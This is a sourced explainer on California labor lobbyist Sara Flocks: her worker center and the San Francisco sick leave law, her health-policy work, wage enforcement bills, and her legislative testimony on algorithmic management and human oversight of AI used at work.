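# Sara Flocks: Her Career in the California Labor Movement and Her Work on AI

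## From the farm workers' union to a San Francisco worker center

Sara Flocks is a lobbyist and campaigner for the California Federation of Labor Unions, until recently called the California Labor Federation. It is the state body of the AFL-CIO, the main national federation of unions, and represents about 2.3 million union members. The federation lobbies the legislature and campaigns in elections on behalf of individual unions, which bargain with employers themselves. Its president is Lorena Gonzalez, a former state legislator and, according to the Public Policy Institute of California's *Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher*, the first woman to hold the post.

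Much of the federation's work in Sacramento goes into sponsored bills. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means proposing it, helping to draft it and lobbying for it, while a legislator carries it as its author. The California State Assembly's *Biographies of Panelists* (2024) gives Flocks's title as Legislative and Strategic Campaigns Director. In the news outlet CalMatters' database of legislative hearings, the page *Sarah Flocks* (her first name is misspelled) lists her testimony in June and July 2026 on bills about housing, public works, elections and high-speed rail.

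Before working for the federation, Flocks helped found and run a worker center, a group that organizes low-wage workers without being their union. In *Worker Centers*, Janice Fine (2006) counted 137 in the United States as of May 2005, 122 of which served mainly immigrants. Fine defines worker centers as combining services, such as recovering unpaid wages, with advocacy for better laws and organizing that teaches workers to run their own campaigns. Black activists in the Carolinas and immigrants in New York, El Paso and San Francisco started the first centers in the late 1970s and early 1980s, as factories closed and lower-paid service jobs replaced factory work. Flocks's Assembly biography lists Fine's book among the publications that profile her work. Flocks began with students who had jobs, whereas most of the centers Fine studied closely grew out of immigrant communities.

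### Farm workers, Proposition 21 and a study of working students

The fullest account of Flocks's early career is Colin Asher's *Victories in the New Labor Movement*, a 2007 profile of her worker center. In 2000 she was working for the United Farm Workers. In her free time she organized with youth groups against Proposition 21, a state ballot measure that raised penalties for juvenile offenders and lowered the age at which courts could try children as adults for some crimes. The youth campaign put on concerts, canvassed door to door and held sit-ins at businesses. The Nation's *California Youth Take Initiative* covered one protest in which four hundred teenagers pushed into the lobby of the San Francisco Hilton to ask why the company had helped fund the measure. Proposition 21 passed anyway, carrying every voting district outside the Bay Area. But the young people's energy impressed Flocks,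 and Asher dates her first idea of a young workers' group to that year.

She then left the union for a research job at the UC Berkeley Labor Center. There, Asher reports, she surveyed students at Laney College, a community college in Oakland, and found that many worked, mostly in services, and that almost none belonged to a union.

Her published research from this period is a study with Stuart Tannock, *I Know What It's Like to Struggle* (Tannock and Flocks, 2003), in the *Labor Studies Journal*. In the fall of 2001, they interviewed 45 working students, for about an hour each, at a college they gave the pseudonym "Gateway." They sought students aged 18 to 25 in the cafeteria, in the library and on the main quad, and some teachers offered extra credit for taking part. Two-thirds of the jobs the students had held were in retail or food service.

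The students complained first about a lack of respect. Managers and customers shouted at them, and employers falsely accused them of wrongdoing. They earned the legal minimum or close to it, and hardly any had benefits. Scheduling did the most direct harm to their studies, because employers posted short shifts a few days ahead and then pressed people to stay longer. One student took a "part-time" job as a bank teller, ended up working 40 to 45 hours a week, and dropped out of college. Another, who waited tables for eight hours without a break, looked up the state's break rules and showed them to his managers. They then gave him extra jobs, such as sweeping outside, and began to object when he was a few minutes late. Tannock and Flocks concluded that workers in such workplaces cannot protect their rights just by knowing them.

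Forty-five interviews at one college cannot show how common any of this was, and the sample matched the student body less well than Tannock and Flocks suggested. Asian Americans made up a third of the college but 9 percent of the interviewees. The study is more useful for its explanation of why these workers so rarely organized. A majority thought a union would help them personally, but they saw themselves as students passing through and counted on a degree to get them out of the job, so few put effort into improving it. High turnover also made it hard for unions to carry through an election and then a contract campaign, and unions built on seniority tended to overlook their youngest members. Among other remedies, Tannock and Flocks called for political organizing to change labor law, which is roughly what Flocks went on to do.

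### Young Workers United

Flocks spent two years applying for grants and lining up donors. The first grant came in 2002 and paid her co-founder Nato Green and the organizer Sonya Mehta. Flocks worked without pay for the first year and kept her research job. The new group, Young Workers United, had a closet-sized office on Golden Gate Avenue that the hotel and restaurant workers' union, Unite Here Local 2, provided rent-free. By 2007 the group had four employees and about 50 active members. It still exists, under the name Trabajadores Unidos Workers United.

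"Unions are designed for a different economy," Flocks told Asher. To represent a workplace, a union normally has to win a majority vote and then negotiate a contract, and both steps depend on the workers who start the process staying to finish it. One member of the center, Alicia Hershey, had held 18 jobs by age 24 and usually stayed in each for six months to a year. Young Workers United skipped the vote and the contract. It needed only an active minority in a workplace, and it charged no dues. Someone with a grievance had to find co-workers who shared it, attend one committee meeting and help other members twice. In return, the group helped them confront the employer through negotiation, leaflets to customers, street protest or a lawsuit. It also spent heavily on political education, on the theory that members would take their organizing skills with them when they changed jobs.

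The drawback of this freedom is that a worker center has no contract to enforce against an employer, so it depends on the law and the agencies that enforce it. The group reported that its members won $150,000 in wage claims in 2006. The California State Assembly biography credits it with "millions of dollars in lost wages." Five years at the 2006 rate would be $750,000, so the larger figure must include bigger years, lawsuits or money won after Flocks had left.

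Flocks concluded that in an industry of small, fast-changing workplaces, organizers had to raise standards for the whole city at once. The group joined the 2003 campaign that gave San Francisco the highest minimum wage in the country, and three years later it wrote a law of its own.

### The paid sick leave campaign

In 2006, Young Workers United surveyed 300 service workers about their jobs to find its next citywide campaign. Lack of paid sick leave was a top concern and produced the most moving stories. One woman had gone to work at an ice cream parlor with laryngitis and answered customers by writing on a pad. The group took the results to Chris Daly, who represented its district on the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. Daly called a hearing at City Hall, and the group filled the room with members. It then drafted an ordinance "literally on butcher paper on our office walls,"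 Mehta told Asher.

The group also formed a coalition that included the Chinese Progressive Association, a union of hospital residents, a parents' organization and Local 2. The coalition chose to go to the voters rather than the Board. According to Labor Notes' *Winning Sick Leave at the Citywide Level*, the coalition expected business groups to spend money and influence fighting the law at the Board, and polls showed strong public support. Five supervisors backed the measure, which went on the November ballot as Proposition F.

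The campaign cost $15,000, most of it for 100,000 pieces of literature in English, Spanish and Cantonese. Coalition members called voters, canvassed and visited restaurants. Naomi Nakamura, a member, told Labor Notes that the coalition had presented sick days as a human right and had not wanted to play on consumers' fear of illness. But another member chased students around the City College campus in a germ costume, and the group held press conferences in front of a wall of Kleenex boxes. On November 7, 2006, 61 percent of voters approved the measure, the first law of its kind in the country.

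It is hard to establish how much of this was Flocks's doing. According to her California State Assembly biography, she "ran the campaign." Asher, writing within a year of the vote, credits the group and relies on Mehta for the account of the drafting and the campaign. None of the members quoted in Labor Notes is Flocks. These accounts are compatible, since she co-directed the organization, but neither article distinguishes her work from her colleagues'.

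The ordinance gives workers one hour of paid sick leave for every 30 hours worked, starting 90 days after hiring. They can save up to 72 hours, or 40 if the employer has fewer than 10 workers, and can use the time when they are ill or to look after a relative. After the first 90 days, a waiter who works 30 hours a week earns enough leave to cover an eight-hour shift every eight weeks.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness for the people the center organized, because someone who leaves a job after six months, as Hershey often did, will have earned only about 13 hours. SPUR's *Proposition F* (2006), a voter guide from a local policy group, adds that workers could not cash out unused hours when they left.

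### Complaints, answers and later evidence

Employers' groups objected mostly to the haste. Jim Lazarus of the San Francisco Chamber of Commerce told Asher that the measure "fell out of the blue." Daly and Young Workers United had come to the Chamber five days before the ballot deadline. They met twice, and Lazarus thought the measure needed more time for negotiation and amendment. Kevin Westlye of the Golden Gate Restaurant Association, which stayed neutral in the election, said his members had one day to suggest changes.

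The other complaint was paperwork. In *Employers' New Headache*, Ober and Lynd (2006) told clients of Littler Mendelson, a law firm that represents only management, that the law left them uncertain on several points. Westlye called sick pay "a little onerous to track" and said the association had at first taken five or six calls a day from confused restaurateurs. By the time Asher's profile appeared, the calls had fallen to one or two a week, and Westlye did not consider the economic impact on restaurants a large issue.

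Flocks gave her answer at a public event in New York in May 2008, which a blogger wrote up for Daily Kos. She said the cost of sick leave was minimal because keeping sick people at home raises productivity and stops disease from spreading. She largely agreed with the employers about paperwork, saying that small business owners had worried more about keeping track of the days than about paying for them. Many had wanted to offer sick leave, she said, but held back because their competitors did not, and a law that bound everyone removed that problem. She also said that the group had negotiated with opponents, including the restaurant association, and had written a law that all sides could accept. That fits poorly with Westlye's single day, but it is a fairer description of what followed the vote, when the Board put off enforcement until June 2007 and Lazarus met the group twice more. Lazarus,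 who was pressing for an exemption for very small businesses, found its members open to negotiation and said that they "stood by what they agreed to."

The main evidence on the law's effects comes from *San Francisco's Paid Sick Leave Ordinance* (2011), for which Drago and Lovell surveyed 727 employers and 1,194 workers on behalf of the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR), a Washington research group. They estimated that 59,000 people, 17 percent of the city's workforce, had gained coverage. The typical worker with sick leave took three days a year, and a quarter took none. The results support Flocks on cost, with 14 percent of employers saying that profits had suffered, 71 percent seeing no change and most of the rest not knowing. They also give some support to the restaurants' complaint about paperwork. The law was somewhat or very difficult to administer for 31 percent of all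 firms and 58 percent of those in hotels and food service.

Low-paid workers had a more mixed experience. About half of those in the bottom quarter of earners said their employer had responded by cutting hours, jobs, raises or benefits, or by demanding more work, compared with 17 percent in the top quarter. Around one employer in six was still breaking the law by offering no sick leave. The true share may well be higher, because only 19 percent of the firms the surveyors tried to reach took part, and those breaking the law had little reason to. Flocks, by then at the federation, and a member of Young Workers United sat on the study's advisory group alongside city officials and university researchers, so the study was not independent of the campaign.

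Maxford Nelsen of the Freedom Foundation, a conservative policy group, later reviewed the same survey and emphasized that the sectors with the largest gains in coverage had the most difficulty with the law. Drago and Lovell's tables support this for hotels and restaurants, where the share of firms offering sick leave rose from 24 to 62 percent.

If the law caused job losses, those businesses are also where one would expect to find them. The institute reported in *San Francisco Employment Growth Remains Stronger with Paid Sick Days Law* (2011) that jobs in hotels and food service grew by 3.1 percent in San Francisco and by 1.4 percent in the surrounding counties between 2007 and 2008. These figures don't prove that the law caused no job losses, because San Francisco differs from those counties in many other ways, but they would be hard to reconcile with a large loss.

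In 2007, soon after the group's fifth anniversary and before the law was well established, Flocks left for Harvard, where she earned a master's degree in public administration at the Kennedy School. She had previously studied at UC Berkeley. Mehta took over many of her duties. At the anniversary party, in a bar in the Mission District, Flocks said goodbye in tears. She told Asher that one member had just become a researcher for the Democratic Party and that she wanted others to run for office.

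## Health coverage, wage enforcement and her rise at the federation

Flocks joined the federation in 2010, according to the Healthy California for All Commission's *Commission Member Biographies*. She specialized in health care and worked with unions on containing its cost. News reports from 2013 call her a policy coordinator, and she still had that title in January 2020, when the county health executives' association (CHEAC) listed her as a member of the new state commission in *Newsom Launches Healthy California for All Commission, Announces Appointments*. By August 2024 she was Legislative and Strategic Campaigns Director.

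No available document gives the date of her promotion to director. According to her California State Assembly biography, she was policy coordinator for 11 years, which would put the promotion in about 2021 if counted from 2010. Caitlin Vega, an earlier legislative director, was the federation's general counsel by April 2023, when she led a workshop announced in the UCLA Institute for Research on Labor and Employment's *California Labor Policy Strategies* (2023). That is consistent with a change in 2021 or 2022, but it doesn't show that Flocks took over Vega's job. If Flocks was promoted in 2021, she was already a director when Lorena Gonzalez took charge of the federation in July 2022.

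### AB 880 and the "Walmart loophole"

In Flocks's early years at the federation, its big health care fight was over AB 880, a 2013 bill about large employers whose workers relied on Medi-Cal, California's public insurance for people on low incomes. Under the Affordable Care Act (ACA), the 2010 federal health law, employers with 50 or more full-time workers had to offer affordable coverage or risk a penalty. But an employer owed the penalty only if a full-time worker got subsidized insurance through the state's exchange, the new marketplace for private plans. Workers who qualified for Medi-Cal or averaged under 30 hours a week did not trigger it.

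California was about to open Medi-Cal to childless adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the federal poverty level, or $15,415 for a single person. Someone who worked 35 hours a week at $8 an hour would make $14,560 a year and qualify, at no cost to the employer. At $9 an hour, the same person would make $16,380 and have to use the exchange instead, which could trigger the employer penalty. Jimmy Gomez, the Los Angeles Democrat who carried AB 880, called this a "perverse incentive" in California Healthline's *Bill Targets Employer Health Care Loophole*.

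The bill would have charged employers with 500 or more workers for each worker who worked more than eight hours a week and had Medi-Cal because of low income. The California State Assembly's floor analysis, *AB 880* (2013), puts the charge at 110 percent of large employers' average cost of covering an employee, scaled to the time the person worked. Insuring a worker would usually have been cheaper than paying the penalty. The money would have gone into Medi-Cal, partly to raise its payments to doctors and clinics. The bill would also have prohibited employers from cutting hours to avoid the charge and from punishing workers who enrolled.

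The accounts record only a small part for Flocks in the argument. In California Healthline's *Union Backs Bill To Fine Big Businesses With Workers in Medi-Cal*, she names Wal-Mart, various restaurant chains and janitorial companies as businesses the bill might reach. Retail and restaurants were also the industries her worker center had organized. Steve Smith, the federation's spokesman, described the campaign. By late May it had collected about 12,000 signatures, bought online advertisements, brought dozens of union members to the Capitol and mailed fliers to the constituents of a Republican who had voted no in committee. These accounts don't identify who drafted the bill or planned the campaign.

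Supporters argued that taxpayers were covering a cost employers should bear, and that the ACA would make this worse by rewarding employers for keeping hours short. Gomez said several large companies had already begun to cut hours and benefits. According to estimates he cited from a forthcoming study by the UC Berkeley Labor Center, where Flocks had once worked, 250,000 parents employed by firms of this size already had Medi-Cal and another 290,000 adults would join them.

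The California Chamber of Commerce put AB 880 on its list of "job killers." In *AB 880 Hurts Part-Time Workers, Increases Discrimination Litigation, Imposes New Penalties* (2013) and other statements, it objected that the bill applied to people who worked as little as eight hours a week, applied to large nonprofits as well as companies, and invited lawsuits by making Medi-Cal enrollment a protected status. The Chamber said that employers had long covered full-time staff, but that covering part-timers went well beyond common practice. It expected firms to hire fewer people who were entering or re-entering the workforce. Farm groups in the San Joaquin Valley also predicted fewer jobs.

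The Chamber also complained that the charge per worker far exceeded the federal penalty of $2,000. This comparison is misleading, because an employer without a health plan owed the $2,000 for every full-time worker after the first 30, while AB 880's charge applied only to workers with Medi-Cal. A firm with 1,000 full-time workers and no plan would owe a federal penalty of $1.94 million. If 100 of those workers had Medi-Cal, AB 880 would add roughly $620,000, based on the $5,615 average for individual coverage in CalChamber's *Newly Identified ‘Job Killer’ Increases Health Care Costs, Litigation*.

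The Chamber had a stronger argument about employers that did offer insurance. As CalChamber (2013) pointed out after the vote, such a firm would still have paid if a worker chose Medi-Cal. The bill barred the firm from steering workers either way and from asking about family income, which partly determines who qualifies. These rules had a good reason, since employers might otherwise have pressed people to stay off Medi-Cal and go uninsured, but they left firms liable for a cost they could neither control nor fully predict.

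It was also unclear how much money the bill would raise. The Assembly's fiscal staff suggested tens of millions of dollars if it covered 250,000 workers. That is less than $400 per worker, which is hard to reconcile with a charge of about $6,200 for a full-time worker unless most of the 250,000 worked very few hours.

AB 880 contained an urgency clause, which would have let it take effect at once, and needed two-thirds of the Assembly, or 54 votes. On June 27, 2013, it got 46, with 27 against. Democrats held enough seats to pass it alone, but three voted no and five did not vote. Gonzalez, then a newly elected Assembly member, spoke for it on the floor. Gomez won the right to bring the bill back, then asked to have it set aside. It died on the inactive file in February 2014, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2014).

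Accounts of why the eight Democrats held out come mostly from partisans. Cohn, in *Backroom Fix*, blames business money. He reports that the Chamber's political committees had given or spent more than $549,000 for four of the eight before the 2012 election, and that Walmart gave $4,000 each to four of them a week before the vote. Cohn's outlet, Capital & Main, has received money from the federation. Grimes (2013), in *Assembly shelves Walmart health care mandate*, suggests that some of the eight represented moderate districts, expected hard races against Republicans and had to show independence from labor. That article appeared on CalWatchdog, a site hostile to unions. Both explanations could be true. The donations show whom business groups wanted in office, but not whether the money changed anyone's vote. The most suggestive case is Raul Bocanegra, who supported the bill in committee in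 May, received one of the Walmart contributions in June and then did not vote.

### The Healthy California for All Commission

Flocks's next prominent role in health policy was on the Healthy California for All Commission, which the state set up in 2019 to plan for "unified financing," a single system that would pay for everyone's care in place of the mix of employers, private insurers and public programs. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020), called for options, and single payer, in which the government itself pays doctors and hospitals, was one possibility. Toni Atkins, the leader of the state Senate, appointed Flocks as one of 13 voting members. The only other voting member from a union was Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association.

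In September 2021 the commission discussed a survey of 2,000 Californians with low incomes, 90 percent of whom wanted a system that treated everyone with dignity and respect. According to the *Healthy CA for All Commission September 23 2021 meeting synopsis* (2021), which paraphrases the speakers, Flocks found the level of disrespect and discrimination striking and wanted the state to measure it and hold providers accountable. The working students she interviewed twenty years earlier had also complained first about disrespect.

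The main dispute that day was over federal money. Medicare and Medicaid, the federal programs for older and poorer people, accounted for about a third of the state's health spending. Comsti argued that California could bring them into its own system under existing waivers, which let federal officials suspend certain rules. Andy Schneider, a Medicaid specialist at Georgetown University, replied that the waivers did not allow this and that Congress would have to change the law.

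Flocks also discussed another obstacle, ERISA, a federal law that limits what states can require of employers' benefit plans. She said there were many creative ways around it without changing federal law, though the minutes include no example. She also pointed to the large tax break for job-based coverage. If Californians stopped using it, the state and federal governments would both save money, and she thought the state could use that as leverage.

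At the commission's November meeting on cost, Ken Jacobs of the UC Berkeley Labor Center projected that health spending in California would rise from $517 billion in 2022 to $675 billion in 2031. He estimated that unified financing would save between $323 billion and $496 billion over the decade if it cut administrative costs and drug prices and slowed the growth of spending. Flocks responded that high prices drove costs more than heavy use of care did, according to the *Healthy CA for All Commission November 17 2021 meeting synopsis* (2021). She blamed mergers and weak competition, which she said left some areas with higher costs and worse care. She said savings could go toward housing and reducing pollution, which also affect health. But she did not want the savings to come from the workforce, and she warned that hospitals might use cost control as a reason to attack nurse staffing ratios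 or earthquake safety rules.

William Hsiao, the Harvard economist who designed Taiwan's single-payer system, warned that if the state went after prices, hospitals and doctors would organize to defeat a reform that reduced their income. He said the state should look first to fraud and waste. At the last meeting, in April 2022, Flocks still recommended his seven-step plan, most of it about containing costs, as part of the foundation for what came next.

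The commission finished its report 14 months after the original deadline. It endorsed unified financing and warned that without action annual spending would grow by $158 billion in less than a decade. Eleven of the 12 voting members present, including Flocks, agreed that the report met the terms of the statute and should go to the governor and legislature. According to the minutes in Healthy California for All Commission (2022), Flocks praised the revised draft but thought that most of it should have been about concrete next steps, and she wanted more discussion of how to get corporate profits out of health care.

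Comsti cast the only no vote. She said the report hardly used the term "single payer," blurred the difference between single payer and a system that kept health plans as middlemen, and gave the legislature no recommendations. Hsiao voted yes but complained that the report set no deadlines or benchmarks, and said California was still far from unified financing. A single-payer bill, AB 1400, had already failed that year.

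### Stolen tips and public works

More recently, Flocks has worked on bills that help the state enforce existing wage laws. Enforcement was a familiar problem from her years at the worker center. One of the bills was SB 648, Senator Lola Smallwood-Cuevas's 2025 bill on stolen tips. California already prohibited employers from taking workers' tips, but the Labor Commissioner, who handles wage claims for the state, could not issue citations for it. The bill let the commissioner issue citations and sue. Smallwood-Cuevas argued that workers needed the state's help because few lawyers would take a case over tips.

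Smallwood-Cuevas introduced Flocks as the bill's witness on April 9, but Flocks was held up in another committee. CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2025), shows that her colleague Elmer Lizardi stated the federation's support in a couple of sentences. Nobody spoke against the bill. It passed the Senate 38–0 and the Assembly 75–0. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Legislation Grants Authority to California Labor Commissioner to Enforce Labor Code Provisions* (2025).

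SB 909, by the same senator, met more resistance. It concerned public works, which are construction projects paid for with public money. Contractors on these projects must generally pay a minimum rate called the prevailing wage. The federation sponsored the bill with the operating engineers' union, and Flocks testified for it before the Assembly's labor committee on June 10, 2026. She said California has some of the best labor laws in the country, but "none of that matters if those laws are not enforced." She said penalties had to be high enough that employers could not treat wage theft as a cost of doing business, and she liked that the bill raised penalties and put money back into the enforcement agencies.

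Felipe Fuentes, for the Associated General Contractors of California, said his members supported fair enforcement but objected to the bill's design. He said that higher fees would burden small and midsize firms, that higher penalties would punish clerical mistakes, and that a main contractor could be liable for its subcontractors' mistakes. He also objected to funding enforcement from the penalties it produced. He argued that the state's real problem was delay, and that larger penalties would lead to more appeals and longer delays.

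The committee's chair, Liz Ortega, backed the bill but shared some of that last worry. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Labor and Employment* (2026), she cited a backlog of more than 47,000 wage claims and doubted that a department "not doing their job" could take on more. Smallwood-Cuevas replied that the bill would at least bring in revenue when the state was short of it.

The final version partly addressed Ortega's concern but moved further from what the contractors wanted. When Flocks testified, the bill sent half of the penalties to the state's public works enforcement fund. As enacted in September 2026, it sends the fund all the penalties the Labor Commissioner receives and allows the fund to pay for adequate staffing, according to CalMatters' *SB 909* (2026). It also raises the limit on contractors' annual registration fees from $800 to $1,000. Whether this shortens the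 delays will depend on how much the legislature releases from the fund and whether the commissioner can hire.

Much of Flocks's work in 2026 had nothing to do with AI. CalMatters' list of her summer testimony includes four bills, none about AI, with hearings between June 22 and July 1. The housing bill dealt with labor standards for developers who receive permission to build more densely. Ten days are too few, however, to show how she divided her year. On June 10 she went almost directly from SB 909 to SB 951, a bill on workers displaced by AI, before the same committee.

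## Her argument about AI at work and the employers' answer

California's unions were fighting employers over the use of software to manage workers before chatbots became common. In 2021, Lorena Gonzalez, then in the Assembly, wrote AB 701, which bars warehouses from setting quotas that keep people from taking breaks or working safely. Amazon and other companies used software to track each worker's pace. Gig companies such as Uber went further and used apps to assign work, rate drivers and cut off their access. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers.

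AB 701 was Gonzalez's bill, and Flocks's part in it is unclear. By August 2024, Flocks's California State Assembly biography described her as having worked "extensively" on technology and automation. She collaborated with Annette Bernhardt, who runs the Technology and Work Program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, where Flocks used to work. Bernhardt has said she worries less about AI taking jobs than about algorithms treating people like machines, according to The Markup's *Fearing AI Will Take Their Jobs, Workers Plan a Long Battle*.

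In the fall of 2023, the federation brought its unions together for a day to discuss AI. Actors, writers and janitors took part, and the meeting produced what Flocks called labor's principles on AI, automation and technology. She gave copies to legislators at a hearing the next August but did not read them out. Bernhardt, who spoke just before her, listed the principles that unions and worker advocates in general had developed, and the federation's are probably similar:

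- Workers should know which data-driven tools their employer uses.
- Employers should meet set standards when they monitor workers or rely on algorithms, and the law should ban unproven tools.
- Workers should be able to override a system to prevent harm.
- Workers should have the right to organize and to bargain over new technology.
- Workers should get training as their jobs change.
- Someone should test each tool before use for discrimination, deskilling, injuries and job losses.
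- Government agencies should enforce the rules, and workers should be able to sue.

The national AFL-CIO published its own principles in October 2025. The first principle in its *AI in the Workplace* is to strengthen labor rights and widen collective bargaining, including over new technology.

### The Luddites

At the August 2024 hearing, held jointly by the Assembly's labor and privacy committees, Flocks told the story of the Luddites, who smashed the new looms and knitting machines that English textile employers were introducing in 1811. She said people had called her a Luddite for refusing to give up her BlackBerry, but in her account, which she credited to Brian Merchant's book *Blood in the Machine*, the Luddites objected to employers who used machines to undercut labor standards, rather than to technology itself. They wanted trained apprentices to run the machines, as well as decent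 pay, pensions and control over their hours. Employers refused to negotiate, and they put the machines in dangerous factories where children worked. Machine-breaking became a capital offense, the movement collapsed, and workers needed generations to win a minimum wage and a ban on child labor.

Flocks concluded that the state should set rules while a technology is still new. She said the standards on Bernhardt's list were basically what the Luddites had demanded. She also thought AI was harder to bargain over than a loom, because workers cannot see inside it or take it apart. She did not consider AI neutral, since companies such as Walmart and Amazon were paying for its development so they could watch workers and cut labor costs. According to CalMatters' machine-generated transcript, which garbles many names, she said one firm sold a "union vulnerability index" that rated how likely workers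 were to join a union.

The comparison with the Luddites fits workers who keep their jobs best. An employer can offer training and better hours to whoever runs the machine, but that doesn't help a cashier replaced by it. Chris Tilly, a UCLA professor who testified later that day, blamed self-checkout for a decline in cashiers. He said their number fell by 14 percent in grocery stores between 2019 and 2022, while total employment in those stores fell by only 3 percent. In general merchandise stores such as Target, the number fell by 23 percent even as total employment grew.

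### Replacing workers and controlling them

The agenda for that hearing, the California State Assembly's *AI in the Workplace* (2024), listed no employer or business group among the witnesses. Flocks faced an employers' representative on October 23, 2025, before a Senate select committee chaired by Josh Becker, a Democrat from Silicon Valley. By then she was distinguishing tools that replace workers, such as self-checkout, driverless cars and AI actors, from tools that control workers, which she called "labor exploiting." The second kind is harder to spot, but she thought workers were now more likely to be managed by a machine than replaced by one.

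Most of her examples concerned the control of workers. ShiftKey, an app for nursing shifts, has nurses bid against one another so that the software can find who will accept the lowest pay. At UnitedHealthcare, she said, software marked social workers and therapists as idle when they talked to patients instead of using their computers. Call-center software listens to conversations and shows workers an image of a coffee cup when it detects too little energy.

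In CalMatters' *Senate Select Committee on Select Committee on Economic Development and Technological Innovation* (2025), she says that Amazon's armbands, which buzz to direct a worker's movements, are one reason its injury rates are "hundreds of times higher than other warehouses." That cannot be right, because even if only one in 100 workers at other warehouses were injured each year, a rate 200 times higher would mean two injuries a year for every Amazon worker. She may have misspoken, or the transcript may be wrong. A year earlier she had called the rate "extraordinary," and The Markup reports only "higher injury rates" at Amazon, which it links to more intense work. Amazon's spokesman, Steve Kelly, told The Markup that the company encourages employees "to work with intention, not speed" and lets them take short breaks at any time.

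Flocks also told the senators that AI without regulation was an "existential threat" to workers, the economy and a social fabric that was already fraying. She meant social and economic harm, whereas people who work on AI safety often use the phrase for human extinction or AI that escapes human control. When Senator Jerry McNerney asked about unrest, she compared AI to the loss of factory jobs after the North American Free Trade Agreement, which she said had left the Rust Belt with mass unemployment and an opioid crisis. This time, she said, it would happen in every industry at once. The wording may have come from the wider labor movement, because in an AFL-CIO press release the same month Gonzalez had called unregulated AI an existential threat to "workers, the public and humanity." Flocks did not mention humanity, and she did not discuss loss of control over AI in either testimony. She came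 closest when she said that workers should be in charge of the technology and not the other way around, but she was talking about jobs.

She wanted workers involved much earlier, when companies design the tools and when employers decide what to buy. She suggested that public universities could develop tools with unions, since private vendors build what employers will pay for. She also wanted unions to get 180 days' notice before an employer seeks bids for AI tools, and cited a bill by Assemblymember Ash Kalra as a precedent. She was probably referring to AB 96 of 2023, a much narrower measure that requires public transit agencies to notify unions about driverless vehicles.

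These proposals mostly depend on having a union. Flocks said the imbalance of power made it very hard for workers without one to have meaningful input. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, the hearing's last witness, said that in the sectors most exposed to AI, often only 1 to 4 percent of workers belong to unions. That is a strong argument for legislation, which protects people whether or not they have a union. But it also means the workers most exposed to AI would have the least say in choosing the tools.

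### Human oversight and the "human in the loop"

Flocks's last demand was that people make the decisions that matter most, such as whether someone keeps a job or receives public benefits. She insisted on human oversight, in which a person makes the final decision using their own expertise, rather than a "human in the loop." Before the witnesses spoke, McNerney had described his bill, SB 7, as an attempt to keep a human being in the loop. After her testimony, he said he had not clearly thought through the difference.

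One of her examples involves Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver packages on routes that an app sets. Suppose a road is closed, a driver takes another street, and the software recommends ending the driver's access to the app. With a human in the loop, a reviewer might see the driver's name, a score and a button marked "approve." The reviewer knows nothing about the closed road and has a hundred more cases waiting, so they approve the recommendation and the driver loses access. With oversight, the reviewer treats the recommendation as one piece of evidence and can reject it after checking the road and hearing from the driver. Flocks said that real drivers in this position could not even get a person on the phone.

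Outsiders can't easily tell which of the two an employer has. A manager who studies every case and agrees with the software leaves much the same record as one who clicks "approve" all day. Flocks said that reviewers needed a real ability to decide, free of confirmation bias, but she didn't say how an employer could show that its reviewers had that ability.

### The employers' case

Tara Fournier, a human resources consultant from Tustin and deputy state director of the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), gave the employers' answer. SHRM is a professional association with more than 340,000 members. She said 43 percent of organizations used AI for human resources, up from 26 percent a year earlier. Of the HR professionals whose organizations used it in recruiting, 89 percent said it saved time or made them more efficient, 36 percent said it cut costs, and 24 percent said it made them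 better at identifying top candidates.

Her best argument was that software can correct bad human habits. One California employer had struggled to fill entry-level jobs because of outdated degree requirements. After it used AI to look at applicants' experience instead, it got more applicants, hired faster and kept people longer. Another employer said AI had helped it find people from diverse backgrounds who were not looking for work and whom it would otherwise have missed. There is also good evidence that AI can make workers more productive. The California State Senate's background paper for the committee, *Examining The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on California's Workforce* (2025), cites a randomized study in which consultants using generative AI worked faster and better on tasks suited to it but did worse on other tasks.

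Fournier agreed that the law should cover hiring and termination decisions, but she wanted it to focus on high-risk systems and leave basic tools alone. She also asked for time to comply before penalties began. She warned that an overly broad law could cause problems for tools like payroll software. That concern is reasonable, especially since Bernhardt had told the Assembly that regulation should cover a broad range of tools and had named payroll systems as the simplest of them.

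But her figures don't address Flocks's main complaint. They concern hiring, while Flocks was talking mainly about how employers monitor and fire people. They also come from HR departments judging their own tools, mostly on time and money. Even in hiring, only a quarter of users thought AI made them better at finding top candidates. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who studies hiring software, had told the Assembly in 2024 about one program that gave applicants extra points for the word "baseball" on a résumé and fewer for "softball." When she spoke German to another program, which was meant to score spoken English, it gave her six out of nine.

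### Whether employers will keep people in charge

Fournier and Flocks both said they wanted human oversight. Fournier described it as having a human present wherever a major decision affects someone's employment, which is less than the authority and independent judgment Flocks wanted. They also disagreed about how to get it. Fournier said many of her clients were adding AI policies to their employee handbooks. Flocks said some companies do keep people in charge voluntarily, but the law should make it standard. When McNerney asked how many companies use AI irresponsibly, Fournier did not have a number. When Becker asked her for an example of a good regulation, she promised to get back to him.

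Flocks cited figures from what she called a recent survey of employers. They match Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, a June 2025 survey of 1,342 American managers who had people reporting to them. About 61 percent used AI to make decisions about those people, and the percentages Flocks quoted apply only to those managers. The last column below converts them into approximate shares of all the managers surveyed.

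| What managers used AI for | Managers who use AI to manage people | All managers surveyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raises | 78% | 48% |
| Promotions | 77% | 47% |
| Layoffs | 66% | 40% |
| Final decisions without human input, often or always | 21% | 13% |

Flocks quoted the figures accurately and made clear that the first three described managers who use AI. She understated the last one, because another 24 percent of the managers who used AI this way sometimes let it decide alone. The survey is weaker than it looks, because a résumé website paid for it, respondents joined online, and managers without an associate degree or a household income of $75,000 could not take part. More than half of the managers who used AI relied mainly on ChatGPT. The survey's phrase "use AI to determine" covers both a manager who asks a chatbot for advice about a raise and a warehouse that fires people by formula,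 though these are quite different practices.

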